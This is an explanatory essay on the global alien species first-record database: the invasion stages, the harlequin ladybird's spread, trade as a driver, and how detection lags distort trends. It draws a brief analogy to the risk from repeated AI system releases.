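# The unsaturated rise in alien species records and what it implies for repeated AI releases

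## What a first record counts, and why AI researchers might use it

Alien species are plants, animals, fungi and micro-organisms that people have moved beyond their native range, either deliberately or by accident, for example in cargo. Ecologists study them because some damage crops, native wildlife or human health. In *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) built a global database of the year each species was first reported in each region. They found that the yearly number of new reports had climbed for two centuries, and that the total showed no sign of levelling off. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence face a similar question if developers keep releasing new systems in growing numbers. To judge whether the species record can help them, we first need to know what a single entry in it represents.

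Ecologists distinguish between "alien" and "invasive" species, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. An alien species is one that people have moved beyond its native range and that now lives outside cultivation or captivity. It is established when it forms a self-sustaining population in the wild. An invasive alien species is an established one that also spreads and does harm. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, take these definitions from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. They note that neither spread nor harm has an agreed numerical threshold, so two countries could class the same beetle differently. Establishment is a firmer basis for counting, and the large tallies in this field include only established species. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues counted 37,591 of them across 264 regions, which they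 regard as a minimum because every regional list is probably incomplete.

### One ladybird, from Asia to Essex

Most species never become invaders. In *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues divide invasion into four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), with barriers in each that a population has to cross. The barriers are, in order, geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal, and the differing environments that a spreading population meets. A population can fail at any of them. The framework merged an older list of barriers that botanists favoured with an older list of stages that zoologists favoured, and IPBES has since adopted it.

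The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, has passed through all four stages. It is native to Asia and eats aphids, so people took it across the geographic barrier to control pests, to North America from 1916, Europe from 1982 and South America from 1986. Captivity was only a partial barrier. Growers in continental Europe used the beetle mainly in glasshouses, from which some may have escaped, while people elsewhere released it outdoors on purpose.

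*Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird* (Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues, 2010) describes decades of repeated releases in which the ladybird failed to establish a lasting wild population. Observers then found established populations in Louisiana in 1988 and Oregon in 1991, followed by Belgium and Argentina in 2001 and South Africa in 2004.

To trace these populations' origins, Lombaert's team compared beetles from Asia, the invaded areas and a European laboratory strain at 18 genetic markers. They simulated the genetic variation that each of many possible histories would have produced, then checked which simulations best matched the real samples. The two North American populations had come separately from Asia. The South American, African and European populations had come from eastern North America, though the European one had also interbred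 with the laboratory strain. The team call this a bridgehead effect, in which one successful population supplies the colonists for further invasions. They infer that some evolutionary change in eastern North America set it off, partly because the Oregon population spread more slowly and founded no distant colonies, but they did not identify the change.

Nobody deliberately released the beetle in Britain. It flew in from the continent or came with goods. *Ten years of invasion* (Roy and Brown, 2015) traces its history there from the first record, in the Essex village of Sible Hedingham in 2004. The beetles survived the following winter and have bred in Britain since 2005, so they passed the barriers of survival and reproduction. In Orkney and Shetland, people have found isolated adults that seem to have arrived on produce from the mainland, but no young, so those beetles passed only the barrier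 of crossing the sea.

On the British mainland, the beetle spread north at about 105 kilometres a year between 2004 and 2008. By 2009, volunteers had recorded it in 1,022 of the ten-kilometre squares that surveyors divide the country into. It spread partly by flying, but people also carried it by accident. It first reached Scotland in a suitcase, and one early population began with a delivery to a supermarket in Derby.

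A species' harm is harder to establish than its arrival. Thousands of harlequins sometimes gather in a house for the winter and stain the furnishings, which in Britain is mostly a nuisance. The more serious worry is that they harm other ladybirds. Of eight native species that researchers assessed, seven had declined in range, and the declines correlated with the harlequin's arrival, but this doesn't establish that the harlequin caused them. Harlequins eat other ladybirds in the laboratory, and British researchers have found the DNA of two native species in the guts of wild larvae. However, an American field study that Roy and Brown cite found no evidence that harlequins ate ladybird eggs at its sites, and suggested competition for food instead.

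Blackburn and colleagues rightly leave harm out of their framework, because a species can do damage without establishing, as a single fox did on Garden Island in Western Australia. Other species establish and spread widely but appear harmless, although in most of these cases nobody may have looked hard enough for harm. The amount of harm therefore doesn't rise at any fixed rate with the number of established species.

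### From a sighting to a database entry

A first record is the year in which someone first reported an alien species, now established, in a given region. Seebens (2016), in *Global Alien Species First Record Database*, warns that the year of first record often differs from the year of introduction, since a species can live somewhere unnoticed for years (the detection lag). It can also differ from the year of establishment. *Around the world in 500 years*, a later analysis of the same database, describes each entry as the year of the first report in a region where the species "later established". For example, Switzerland's first record of the harlequin ladybird is 2004, when someone found a single one in Basel, although researchers confirmed establishment only in 2006.

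The date of a first record can also change. The survey organisers received two British sightings from 2003 after the 2004 beetle had already become the official first. Lombaert and colleagues date the first record for Europe as a whole to 2001, in Belgium, while *Long Term Monitoring in Switzerland Reveals That Adalia bipunctata Strongly Declines* gives 1999, in Germany. A year or two matters little in a series that runs over centuries, but the date still depends on when people notice and report a beetle as well as on when it arrives.

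For the 2017 paper, the team drew on 102 sources, including online databases, scientific papers, reports and personal collections. They first matched species names to standard checklists so that a plant listed under two names would not be counted twice. When several sources listed the same species in the same region, they kept one first record, preferring peer-reviewed papers and large standardised databases. The sources gave a single year for 87% of records. When a source gave a span of up to 20 years, such as "1940s", the team picked a year within it at random, because always choosing the midpoint would have created false peaks. They discarded longer spans. They recorded a date such as "before 1980" as 1980, which can only make a species look more recent than it was.

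This produced 55,099 first records of 19,031 introduced species. The team then excluded casual species, which turn up in the wild without forming a lasting population, and all records from before 1500, when data are scarce. These exclusions removed about a sixth of the records, leaving 45,813 first records of 16,926 established species in 282 regions.

The regions do not overlap. Most are countries, but the team treated an island as a separate region if it lay in a different climatic or biogeographic zone from its mainland, or had especially good data. Hawaii is therefore separate from the rest of the United States, and Corsica from the rest of France. A species can have one first record in each region, which is why records outnumber species by about 2.7 to one. *From effective biocontrol agent to successful invader* (Camacho-Cervantes, Ortega-Iturriaga and del-Val, 2017) reports that the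 harlequin ladybird has established in at least 59 countries outside its native range, so one species can supply dozens of first records.

Also, not every record corresponds to a separate act of transport. If a beetle establishes in Belgium and then flies to a neighbouring country, that country gains a first record even though nobody carried the beetle there. To test how much this affected their results, Seebens and his co-authors repeated the analysis with only the first record on each continent. The trends were similar, though less clear.

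Coverage is also uneven. Europe, North America and Australasia have been sampled most intensively, and Seebens considers continental and global analyses fairly robust but advises caution with national ones. The database has also kept growing, and its current version, *FirstRecords* 4.0, draws on input files from 2026. *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species* (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens, 2025) combined an earlier version with other global lists and reached 39,700 alien species and other taxa in 289 regions. That is more than twice the species total of 2017, but the increase doesn't measure eight years of new arrivals, because most of the added lists record where a species lives and include species that may have arrived long ago.

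### Rates and running totals

There are two common ways to plot first records, and they can leave opposite impressions. The first-record rate is the number of new records in a year, or in five years. The cumulative number is the running total of records, or of species, up to a given date. Suppose that a country reports the following, all of it invented:

| Year | New first records (the rate) | Cumulative number |
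|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 190 |
| 3 | 80 | 270 |
| 4 | 70 | 340 |
| 5 | 60 | 400 |

The total has quadrupled, rising every year, while the rate has fallen by 40%. Someone looking only at the last column would see a problem getting steadily worse, while a border inspector looking at the middle column might conclude that the new quarantine rules were working. A running total of first records cannot go down, because a record stays in it even if the species later dies out. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, spread widely in Florida and then declined for unknown reasons, but its first record there still counts toward the total.

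For this reason Seebens and colleagues based their 2017 analysis on rates, and they remark that most of the changes they found over time are nearly impossible to see in cumulative numbers. Saturation, the term in their paper's title, means that the cumulative number levels off, which happens only if the rate falls towards zero. The invented country has not reached saturation, although its rate is falling. A finding of "no saturation" is therefore weaker than a finding that the rate is rising, and the paper reports both for most groups of species.

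### Establishments without attempts

The largest omission is failed introductions. People repeatedly released harlequin ladybirds in North America between 1916 and 1988, and none of those attempts would appear in a database of established species. *The invasion history, distribution and colour pattern forms of the harlequin ladybird* reports that early releases in western Ukraine also failed. The casual species that the 2017 team removed are only the failures that someone recorded, and beetles that die in their first cold week usually go unrecorded.

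The database counts recorded establishments but not attempted introductions, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely an introduction is to succeed. A rising first-record rate could mean that people are moving more species around, or that each species moved is more likely to establish, and the counts alone cannot distinguish between the two. Blackburn and colleagues make the related point that, to explain success, researchers should compare the species that passed a given stage with those that failed at that same stage. Comparing invaders with all the world's other species would confuse the ability to survive abroad with whether a species happened to be transported.

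More complete records exist for a few programmes that release species deliberately. In Australia, scientists have looked for insects to attack the shrub *Mimosa pigra*, a serious weed there. They formally assessed at least 45 species, tested 32 in quarantine and released 14. They released one of the 14, the weevil *Sibinia fastigiata*, repeatedly, but it never established. Records like these let researchers estimate what share of releases succeeded. No comparable list of attempts exists for the species that arrive accidentally around the world, in ballast water or potted plants.

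Past failures don't guarantee that a species will keep failing. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a species can fail at a location and later succeed there, as starlings did in New York. In 1987, someone could have been wrongly reassured by the harlequin's seven decades of failure in North America.

People who must estimate a risk with little direct history often start from a reference class, a set of past cases in which the frequency of some outcome serves as a first estimate for the new case. An engineer estimating the cost of a bridge, for example, can look up how far earlier bridges overran their budgets. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included. If AI risk resembles that of a single trial, such as the first test of a new kind of bomb, the relevant number is the chance that this one event goes wrong, and the danger is largely over once it has passed safely. Alien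 species suggest a different class, in which introductions keep coming, most fail or do little, and a few cause lasting damage. If AI releases are like this, where a release means making a distinct system available for use outside its developer's tests, risk remains after a safe release. The total risk also depends on how many more releases follow and on whether one success changes the odds for the next, as the Louisiana beetles did for Europe, South America and Africa.

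## What the global record shows, group by group

Between 1500 and 1800, the world averaged 7.7 first records of established alien species a year. Seebens and colleagues found that the rate then rose for two centuries, slowing only during the two World Wars, and peaked at 585 in 1996. At that rate, four years bring about as many first records as the three centuries before 1800. The years from 1970 to 2014 account for 37% of all first records since 1500, and the trend is similar on mainlands and islands.

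This global curve combines organisms that people move for different reasons, so the team expected the trend to differ between groups. They expected rates to have fallen in recent decades for mammals, birds and vascular plants (including trees, grasses, ferns and flowers), because people have often introduced these on purpose and governments have since tightened their rules. They expected steep recent rises for invertebrates and algae, which mostly travel by accident and are harder to regulate. Rates did rise steeply for invertebrates and algae, and they fell for mammals, but they did not fall for birds or vascular plants.

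### Three shapes of growth

To compare the groups, the team plotted first records in five-year blocks from 1800 and fitted five kinds of curve to the rates. They stopped at 2000, because reports of more recent arrivals are still coming in. Three of the curves turned out to describe the main patterns:

- An exponential curve, *y* = *ae*^(*bx*), in which the rate *y* grows by the same percentage in every unit of time *x*.
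- A hump, which rises to a peak and then falls. The team used a formula called the Weibull distribution for this.
- A sigmoid, *y* = *ax*^*b* / (*x*^*b* + *c*^*b*), in which the rate starts low, steepens, and then flattens out below a ceiling, *a*.

The other two were a straight line and a curve that flattens from the start. For each group, the team kept the curve with the lowest score on Akaike's Information Criterion, which is lower for curves that fit the data closely and higher for curves with more constants. The chosen curve is only the best of the five, and because it ends in 2000, it cannot show a later downturn.

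Insects, crustaceans, molluscs, other invertebrates and algae follow the exponential curve. Their rates of new records grew little until about 1950 and steeply afterwards. Most of these organisms travel as stowaways, for instance in a ship's ballast water or on its hull, or as contaminants of soil and traded goods. People don't import them deliberately, so a change in what people want to import does little to stop them. Laws can help. The United States passed a Plant Quarantine Act in 1912, and arrivals of insects with certain feeding habits later fell there, probably as a result. However, the worldwide rate for insects kept rising.

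Birds and reptiles have followed a similar course, though their rates match import values less closely. For both groups the team point to the pet trade, in which people move animals deliberately but many escape by accident. *The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn 2017) describes the atlas that supplied over 90% of the bird records. The atlas covers 971 bird species that people have introduced somewhere and, unusually, includes failed introductions.

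First records of alien mammals rose to a peak around 1950 and then fell. In the nineteenth century, settlers and enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand founded acclimatisation societies, which imported and released foreign animals and plants. The societies lost public and scientific support in the twentieth century. People also released fewer mammals for hunting and for the fur industry, and stricter rules on animal farming probably reduced escapes. From 1996 to 2000, there were only 19 first records of mammals worldwide.

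The team inferred these causes from history and did not test them against one another. In their later review, Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues add that mammals are easy to detect and that relatively few mammal species are candidates for introduction. They also mention eradications. First records are permanent, so an eradication can lower the rate only by preventing the animals from spreading to a neighbouring country, where they would create another first record.

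First records of fishes also rise and then fall in the 2017 analysis, but the pattern is less clear. There were still 104 first records in 1996–2000, and in Europe the rate never began to fall. Seebens and colleagues attribute this partly to the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869. Fish can swim through it from the Red Sea into the Mediterranean without anyone releasing them, so a ban on releases would not stop them.

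Vascular plants follow the sigmoid curve. Their rate of new records rose steeply in the nineteenth century, when Europeans were settling North America and Oceania and founding botanic gardens around the world. Transport also improved with the Wardian case, a portable greenhouse invented in 1829 that kept plants alive on long voyages. The rate stayed high in the twentieth century, probably because trade grew and people planted more foreign species in farms and gardens. The team had expected it to fall, as it did for mammals.

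These worldwide patterns often do not hold on individual continents. The nineteenth-century surge in plants, for example, is clearest in North America and Oceania. The team found no consistent trend across continents within any one group and could not explain most of the differences.

All three shapes are compatible with "no saturation", because even the rate for mammals, though past its peak, is still above zero. Seebens and colleagues therefore claim that totals were still rising in every group, and rates in most. But they write that accumulation should in theory slow at some point, for example as the supply of species that have yet to arrive runs down.

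### Later counts

The database behind the 2025 review is much larger than the one from 2017. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues merged seven global databases, which together draw on more than 4,000 sources, and obtained 175,980 occurrences of their 37,591 species. An occurrence means that a species lives in a region, whether or not its arrival date is known. On average, each species is established in between four and five regions.

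The table below combines the review's species counts with the shapes from 2017.

| Group | First-record rate up to 2000 | Established alien species (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular plants | Steep rise in the 1800s, then high | 13,081–18,543 |
| Insects | Steep rise after 1950 | 6,795 |
| Fishes | Peak around 1950, then decline | 1,451 |
| Molluscs | Steep rise after 1950 | 826 |
| Crustaceans | Steep rise after 1950 | 813 |
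| Birds | Similar to insects, but less closely tied to imports | 495–877 |
| Algae | Steep rise after 1950 | 270 |
| Mammals | Peak around 1950, then decline | 197–368 |

The table gives ranges because specialist databases apply different criteria from general ones, and the authors advise treating all the counts as estimates. Even so, mammals make up only about 1% of established alien species. Mammals and fishes, the groups whose new records had passed their peak in the 2017 analysis, together account for fewer than one species in twenty, so the decline in their new records hardly affects the global total.

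The review reports that the rate has fallen only for mammals and has risen for all other groups, including fishes, in nearly all regions. Neither paper explains the disagreement about fishes, but it may come from a difference in counting. In the 2017 global curves, a species counts once for every country it reaches, so a fish that anglers stocked in 30 countries during the 1950s would add 30 records to that decade. The 2025 curves follow a few large world regions, and the same fish would count at most once in each. They would therefore give less weight to fish stocked in one country after another, and relatively more to species new to a whole region.

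The African records fit this explanation. In South Africa, introductions of freshwater fish fell after the 1950s, probably because new legislation reduced the demand for angling species. In North Africa, marine species have continued to arrive through the Suez Canal, and that subregion now has 130 of the continent's 187 alien fish species. The global trend for fishes therefore depends on the relative weight of stocked lakes and the canal in the count. The two papers also used different versions of the data, and the review presents smoothed curves, whereas the earlier analysis compared fitted ones. For now, the decline is well supported for mammals but doubtful for fishes.

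In the IPBES *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) put the number of established alien species worldwide at more than 37,000. About 200 new alien species are recorded each year, which adds roughly half a per cent to the total. The 200 are species, whereas the 585 for 1996 are regional records. At about 2.7 records per species, 585 records correspond to 217 species, so this rough check suggests that the two numbers are compatible.

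Roy and colleagues also state that 37% of all known alien species date from 1970 or later. The 2017 paper gave the same percentage for first records, not species. The IPBES figure may therefore be a loose restatement of that result and should not count as independent confirmation.

More than 3,500 of the 37,000 species are known to be invasive. The share is 22% for invertebrates, 14% for vertebrates, 11% for microbes and 6% for plants. Invertebrates have both steeply rising arrivals and the highest known share of harmful species, although these percentages depend on which species researchers chose to study.

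National lists have also continued to grow. The review cites the Czech Republic, where botanists counted 1,378 alien plants in 2002 and 1,576 in 2022, an increase of about ten a year. *The Cyprus Database of Alien Species (CyDAS)* reports that the total on Cyprus has climbed since the 1860s and that unintentional introductions have risen steeply since the 1950s. It gives expanding commerce, urban development and growing interest in looking for alien species as possible causes.

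The first-record database has also grown. *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time*, a study of the small organisms that feed on plants, used a release with 77,375 first records. The 2017 study started from 55,099, but much of the increase may come from older sources that compilers have since found. *FirstRecords* 4.0 still refers users to the 2017 paper for the data's potential and limitations.

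The dataset that Gómez-Suárez and colleagues assembled has 174,034 records that show a species as introduced to a region, but only 82,817 give a year. Anyone studying trends must work with this dated minority and assume that the species in the undated records arrived at similar times.

### Trade as the cause

Seebens and colleagues regard trade as the main reason for the steep rise in accidental arrivals. To test this, they compared first records with the value of imported goods in the same countries for each year from 1870 to 2000. They fitted the curve *R* = *R*max × *M* / (*K* + *M*), where *R* is the first-record rate and *M* is the value of imports. *R*max is the ceiling that the rate approaches as imports grow, and *K* is the level of imports at which the rate reaches half that ceiling. Doubling imports nearly doubles the rate when *M* is low but makes little difference when *M* is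 high.

The correlation between this curve and the actual records was above 0.71 for all the groups that people mostly carry by accident, which means the curve accounts for more than half of the year-to-year variation. For insects, molluscs and algae, the curve flattened at high import values, so each additional dollar of imports came with fewer new records than the last. Their yearly rates still rose because imports grew so much. For crustaceans, vascular plants, mammals and fishes, the team found no such flattening.

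Two series that both rise for a century can easily show a high correlation. The numbers of telephones and entomologists in the world would probably also correlate with first records of insects. The result is consistent with the idea that trade brings species, and it would have counted against that idea if imports had soared while arrivals stayed flat. But it cannot separate the effect of trade from that of everything else that grew over the same period. The trade data also covered only 27 countries in 1870, compared with 185 in 2000. Each added country brought both its imports and its first records into the comparison, which could strengthen the correlation. Inflation is less of a concern, because adjusting import values for rising prices barely changed the results.

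The paper also describes a simple simulation in which individual organisms cross at random from a mainland to an island. When the chance of a crossing rose in proportion to global imports, the simulated rates climbed steeply after 1950, much as the real ones did for most invertebrates and for algae. This shows that growing trade would be enough to produce such a curve, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

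A better test would use a period in which trade shrank, because arrivals should have dropped too if trade drives them. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* (Bonnamour, Gippet and Bertelsmeier, 2021) takes this approach. Economic historians identify one wave of globalisation from about 1820 to 1914, made possible by steamships and railways, and another that began around 1960. Between them, two world wars and the protectionism of the Great Depression reduced international trade.

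The researchers took 7,918 first records of alien insects and 16,348 of alien plants, dated 1750 to 2000, from the first-record database. Naturalists searched harder in some periods than in others, so the researchers measured search effort by the number of native species first recorded in each country each year, since a botanist on an expedition notices native and alien plants alike. They then simulated the alien records that this effort would have produced if new species had arrived at a constant rate. Where the real records exceeded the simulated ones, they inferred that arrivals had been unusually frequent.

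Records of alien insects and plants exceeded the simulation's predictions in two waves. In the first, insect records were on average 143% higher than predicted between 1820 and 1870, and plant records were 39% higher between 1750 and 1870. From about 1900 to 1960, insect records were 19% below the prediction and plant records 20% below. In the second wave, between 1970 and 2000, insect records were 28% above the prediction and plant records 22% above. The first wave probably began earlier for plants because people were already shipping them for food and ornament in the eighteenth century, and because seeds survive slow voyages.

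Bonnamour and colleagues compared these ups and downs with trade openness, which is the world's total imports and exports divided by its total economic output. The excess or shortfall in records correlated with how fast openness was changing from year to year, at 0.65 for insects and 0.75 for plants. This is better evidence for trade's role than the import correlations of 2017, because the two series both rise and fall together.

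The match with trade is still not conclusive. The history has only two waves, so the series had few independent opportunities to diverge, and the authors tried several economic measures before finding that this one fitted best. They also had to leave out some important countries because of gaps in the published data, including the United States and New Zealand for plants and Australia for insects. Trade remains the most plausible explanation for the timing of accidental arrivals, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

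The same study casts doubt on how steep the underlying rise has been. Its simulation with a constant rate of arrival, run without trade, closely tracked the real records, with correlations of 0.94 for insects and 0.93 for plants. Like the import figures, these correlations call for caution because they compare series that mostly rise. But they mean that more searching could have produced much of the growth in the two largest groups in the database, even with no increase in arrivals.

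## How much of the rise is better detection

Any count of reports, including reports of accidents involving AI systems, can grow just because more people are looking. This is hard to correct for with alien species, because hardly anyone recorded how much searching people did in 1850 or 1950.

San Francisco Bay became an early test case. Cohen and Carlton (1998), in *Accelerating Invasion Rate in a Highly Invaded Estuary*, reported that new species were invading the bay and its delta at a high and accelerating rate. Costello and Solow (2003), in *On the pattern of discovery of introduced species*, questioned this kind of inference. They wrote that the common claim that species introductions to the United States have sped up rests partly on a rising rate of discoveries. But discoveries also depend on how much sampling biologists do and on how fast each new population grows, since small populations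 are harder to find.

### A backlog of unseen species

Discoveries can rise for a century even if neither arrivals nor searching changes. Suppose that 10 new species establish in a country every year, and that each species nobody has yet found has a 2% chance of being found in any given year. In the first year there are 10 hidden species, so biologists find 0.2 of a species on average. The other 9.8 stay hidden and 10 more join them, so in the second year they find about 0.4. In year *t* the expected number of discoveries is 10 × (1 − 0.98^*t*), which gives the following:

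| Year | Species arrived so far | Species found so far | Species found that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 500 | 188 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 575 | 8.7 |

Between years 10 and 100, the number of species found each year more than quadruples, only because the backlog of hidden species grows. The number eventually levels off just below 10, when the backlog is so large that biologists find species as fast as new ones arrive.

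The detection lag also hides falls in arrivals. Suppose that after year 100 a new quarantine law halves arrivals to five a year. Ten years later, biologists would still find 8.0 species a year, down from 8.7, a drop so small that a minister might conclude the law had failed.

A change in searching can mislead in the other direction. If biologists doubled their chance of finding each hidden species to 4% after year 50, discoveries would jump in a single year from 6.4 to 12.9, then fall back towards the 10 species arriving each year as the backlog shrank. Someone who saw only the discoveries might describe an invasion crisis followed by a recovery, even though arrivals had stayed the same.

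With constant searching, the yearly count in this example rises fastest at the start and then flattens. The real counts for insects and molluscs steepened after 1950, so a simple backlog like this can't explain them on its own. Either searching or arrivals must have increased as well, or the chance of detection must work differently than the example assumes. Wonham and Pachepsky explored the last possibility in *A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (2006). In their model, constant introduction rates and constant success produce a record that rises exponentially. So the shape of a curve is weak evidence about arrivals unless we also know something about detection.

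### Estimating arrivals from discoveries

Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the rate of species introductions from the discovery record*, turned this objection into a method. Their model treats the expected number of discoveries in year *t* as a sum over all earlier years:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ*(1)*p*(1,*t*) + *μ*(2)*p*(2,*t*) + … + *μ*(*t*)*p*(*t*,*t*)

Here *μ*(*s*) is the number of species introduced in year *s*, and *p*(*s*,*t*) is the chance that a species introduced in year *s* is first found in year *t*. The species must go unnoticed every year before *t* and then be noticed in year *t*. In the example above, *μ* is always 10, and the chance of discovering a species this year if it arrived ten years ago is 0.98^10 × 0.02, or about 1.6%.

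With real data, *μ* and *p* are both unknown. Solow and Costello assumed that introductions grow or shrink by a constant percentage each year, *μ*(*t*) = e^(*β*₀ + *β*₁*t*). If *β*₁ is positive, introductions are accelerating. They also let the chance of detection change over time, as it would if biologists searched harder or if populations became larger and easier to find. They then looked for the parameter values that made the actual discoveries most probable. This method uses only the years of discovery, so it needs no data on search effort.

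Corrected for detection, the estimated rate of introductions to the San Francisco estuary rose from 0.3 a year in 1850 to 2.3 a year in 1995. That is growth of about 1.4% a year, or a doubling roughly every 50 years. The correction did not remove the increase that Cohen and Carlton had inferred.

However, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. A rise in recorded discoveries can result from more arrivals, better detection or both, and the model can separate them only by assuming in advance how each changes over time. *Invasion trends* (McGeoch, Buba and colleagues) points out that the model assumes introductions change exponentially and search effort changes in only one direction, and that neither assumption always holds. A world war, for instance, can interrupt shipping and fieldwork at the same time. The model also can't show arrivals rising, falling and rising again, because an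 exponential curve never changes direction.

### Using native species to measure the search

Another approach is to measure search effort separately. Belmaker and colleagues did this in 2009 for fishes that entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal, and Bonnamour and colleagues later did it using first records of native species.

Bonnamour and colleagues took their native records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an open database that pools museum specimens, publications and amateurs' photographs. They started with more than 40 million insect records and 121 million plant records, removed alien species, and kept only the first record of each native species in each country. This left about half a million records for each group. They set the chance of detection in a given year equal to that year's share of these native first records. If 1% of native first records came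 from 1985, then each hidden alien species had a 1% chance of being found in 1985.

They put these chances into the Solow–Costello equation, held introductions constant, and got the close match with the real records described earlier. This match is weaker evidence against rising arrivals than it first appears, because the yearly shares must add up to 100% between 1750 and 2000, however easy or hard the species are to find. A species present for the whole period would therefore have about a 63% chance of being found in that time, and one that arrived later would have less. This may be realistic for small flies, but it seems low for a conspicuous shrub. If the true chance is higher, the backlog is smaller, discoveries follow arrivals more closely, and less of the rise comes from searching.

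The researchers themselves point out that as botanists run out of native plants to discover, first records of native plants fall even if the botanists search as hard as ever. The method would then underestimate recent search effort and overstate recent arrivals. Biologists have already described most plant species, so the late twentieth-century wave of plant invasions may be smaller than the study suggests. The problem is minor for insects, because biologists have described only about 20% of insect species. The method also assumes that people are equally likely to record a new species whether it is native or alien, which would not be true during a government campaign against foreign pests.

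Buba, Kiflawi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating models for estimating introduction rates of alien species from discovery records*, tested such methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true rate of introduction. They compared four models:

- one that takes every discovery at face value, as if people detected species immediately;
- the Solow–Costello model;
- a version of it in which the chance of detection never changes;
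- a new model that uses outside data on search effort.

The model that did not correct for detection usually performed best when detection was high, but did badly when it was low. In the simulations the researchers considered most realistic, where the chance of detection both rose and fell, outside data on search effort improved the estimates substantially. The performance of all the models depended heavily on how long the record was and how many species it contained per year.

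These results suggest that no single correction suits the whole first-record database. The raw counts are probably misleading for insects, but for mammals, which are easy to see, they may be more reliable than a corrected series built on doubtful assumptions.

### Missing years and missing places

Reporting delays also make the counts for the most recent years too low. A finding can take years to be published and added to a database. Suppose biologists find 100 species every year, and compilers have so far received 90% of the findings from ten years ago but only half of those from three years ago. The database would show a fall from 90 to 50 even though the rate of discovery hadn't changed. This reporting delay differs from the detection lag, which puts a species in too late a year but doesn't remove it from the count.

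Seebens and colleagues stopped their 2017 analysis at 2000 for this reason, and the later projection to 2050 uses data only up to 2005. When the 2017 team included the years after 2000, records for several groups besides mammals and fishes appeared to rise and then fall. The team thought that delays probably explained much of this and that only a longer series could settle the matter. That is reasonable, but the finding of no slowdown therefore applies to the twentieth century, and the 2017 data could not show whether arrivals slowed after 2000.

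Coverage also varies by place and by type of organism. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues found large gaps in Africa and Central Asia, in aquatic habitats, and in most groups other than vascular plants and vertebrates. For bacteria and other inconspicuous organisms, they found records of very few species from very few regions. They conclude that research effort strongly influences the known distribution and trends of alien species. A country with few recorded alien species may therefore simply have few taxonomists.

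Uneven coverage can distort trends as well as maps. When a country compiles its first thorough inventory, species that have lived there for decades may all get their first records within a few years. If poorly studied countries do this one after another, the global rate rises even if arrivals are steady everywhere. Places that nobody has surveyed contribute no records, so the total is too low. The same database can therefore understate the number of alien species while overstating how fast that number is growing.

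### What the defenders reply

Seebens and colleagues think that the detection lag has probably shortened as biologists have searched more, but that this should not change the broad chronology within a group of organisms.

First records of alien mammals fell after 1950, even though biologists were generally searching more. More searching can reduce discoveries only by using up a backlog of unrecorded species, and it is hard to believe that many established populations of deer or squirrels had gone unnoticed. The fall is therefore probably real, and it shows that better searching doesn't automatically increase first records in every group.

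The contrast is weaker evidence about insects. Plant records surged in the nineteenth century and insect records after 1950. A single worldwide increase in searching could not have produced both surges, but separate increases might have, because botanists and entomologists are mostly different people and interest in their subjects may have grown at different times. Bonnamour and colleagues accounted for this by measuring search effort separately for each group.

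Border inspections could provide a further check. An inspector who finds a live beetle in a crate knows within days when it arrived, so there is no long detection lag. But the number of beetles found still depends on how many crates inspectors open, and a beetle caught at the port has not established. Border records would be most useful if they included the crates in which inspectors found nothing. McGeoch and colleagues list the volume of cargo inspected, the area surveyed and the time spent looking for a particular species among the measures of effort that countries could collect. They found no comparable data on search effort for whole countries.

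This gap has become a practical problem for governments. Under the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international conservation agreement, they aim to at least halve the rate at which invasive alien species are introduced and become established by 2030. McGeoch and colleagues simulated a country where 20 species arrived each year for 75 years, followed by 10 a year for 30 years. When biologists found only a tenth of the undetected species each year, the running total of recorded species did not clearly show the halving. A country could therefore be unable to show that it had met its target. Cutting its survey budget could also make it appear to have met a target it had missed.

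### Which conclusions survive

The most doubtful claim is that arrivals have accelerated continuously for two centuries. The 2025 review still opens by stating that the rate of introductions has risen continuously for centuries. Bonnamour and colleagues reject this for insects and plants because they found a slowdown between the two waves. For insects, the excess over the rate that searching alone would predict was far larger in 1820–1870 than in 1970–2000. The early records are sparse, so this doesn't establish that arrivals were faster in the age of steamships than in the age of container ships, but it does make a continuous rise in the rate hard to defend.

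The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that arrivals were more frequent in the late twentieth century than in the decades before. Relative to the number expected from searching alone, insect records were about 1.6 times as high in 1970–2000 as in 1900–1960, and plant records about 1.5 times as high. These ratios are only a rough guide to arrivals, because each year's discoveries include species that arrived long before. They suggest a substantial increase, but a smaller one than the raw curves show.

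McGeoch and colleagues, including Seebens, reached a similar result for plants by a different method. They fitted the Solow–Costello model to first records of invasive alien plants in 151 countries from 1800 to 2000. The estimated rate of introduction was still rising, but more slowly than the rate of discovery. The model put introductions below the rate of discovery in 2000 and probably above it in 1960, as expected if botanists were catching up with older arrivals. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies rely on versions of the same database and share any errors in it.

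The global increase does not hold in every country. When McGeoch and colleagues fitted the model to individual countries, plant introductions were accelerating in Australia, slowing in the United Kingdom, and roughly stable but slowing in Germany. These estimates rest on the same assumptions as the global one, and national records contain fewer species, but they are still a reason not to assume that any particular country follows the worldwide trend.

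The finding that totals have not levelled off is harder to overturn, though a backlog of undiscovered species could in principle produce the same pattern. If arrivals in the worked example stopped after year 100, biologists would still have 425 species to find. They would discover 8.5 the next year, and the yearly count would take about 34 years to halve. A country could therefore keep adding species to its list for decades after the last one arrived. But unless searching increased, the number discovered each year would fall from the first year. Discoveries of insects and plants between 1970 and 2000 exceeded what steady arrivals and the measured search effort would have produced, so it is very unlikely that arrivals had stopped.

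## What saturation means and what would bring it about

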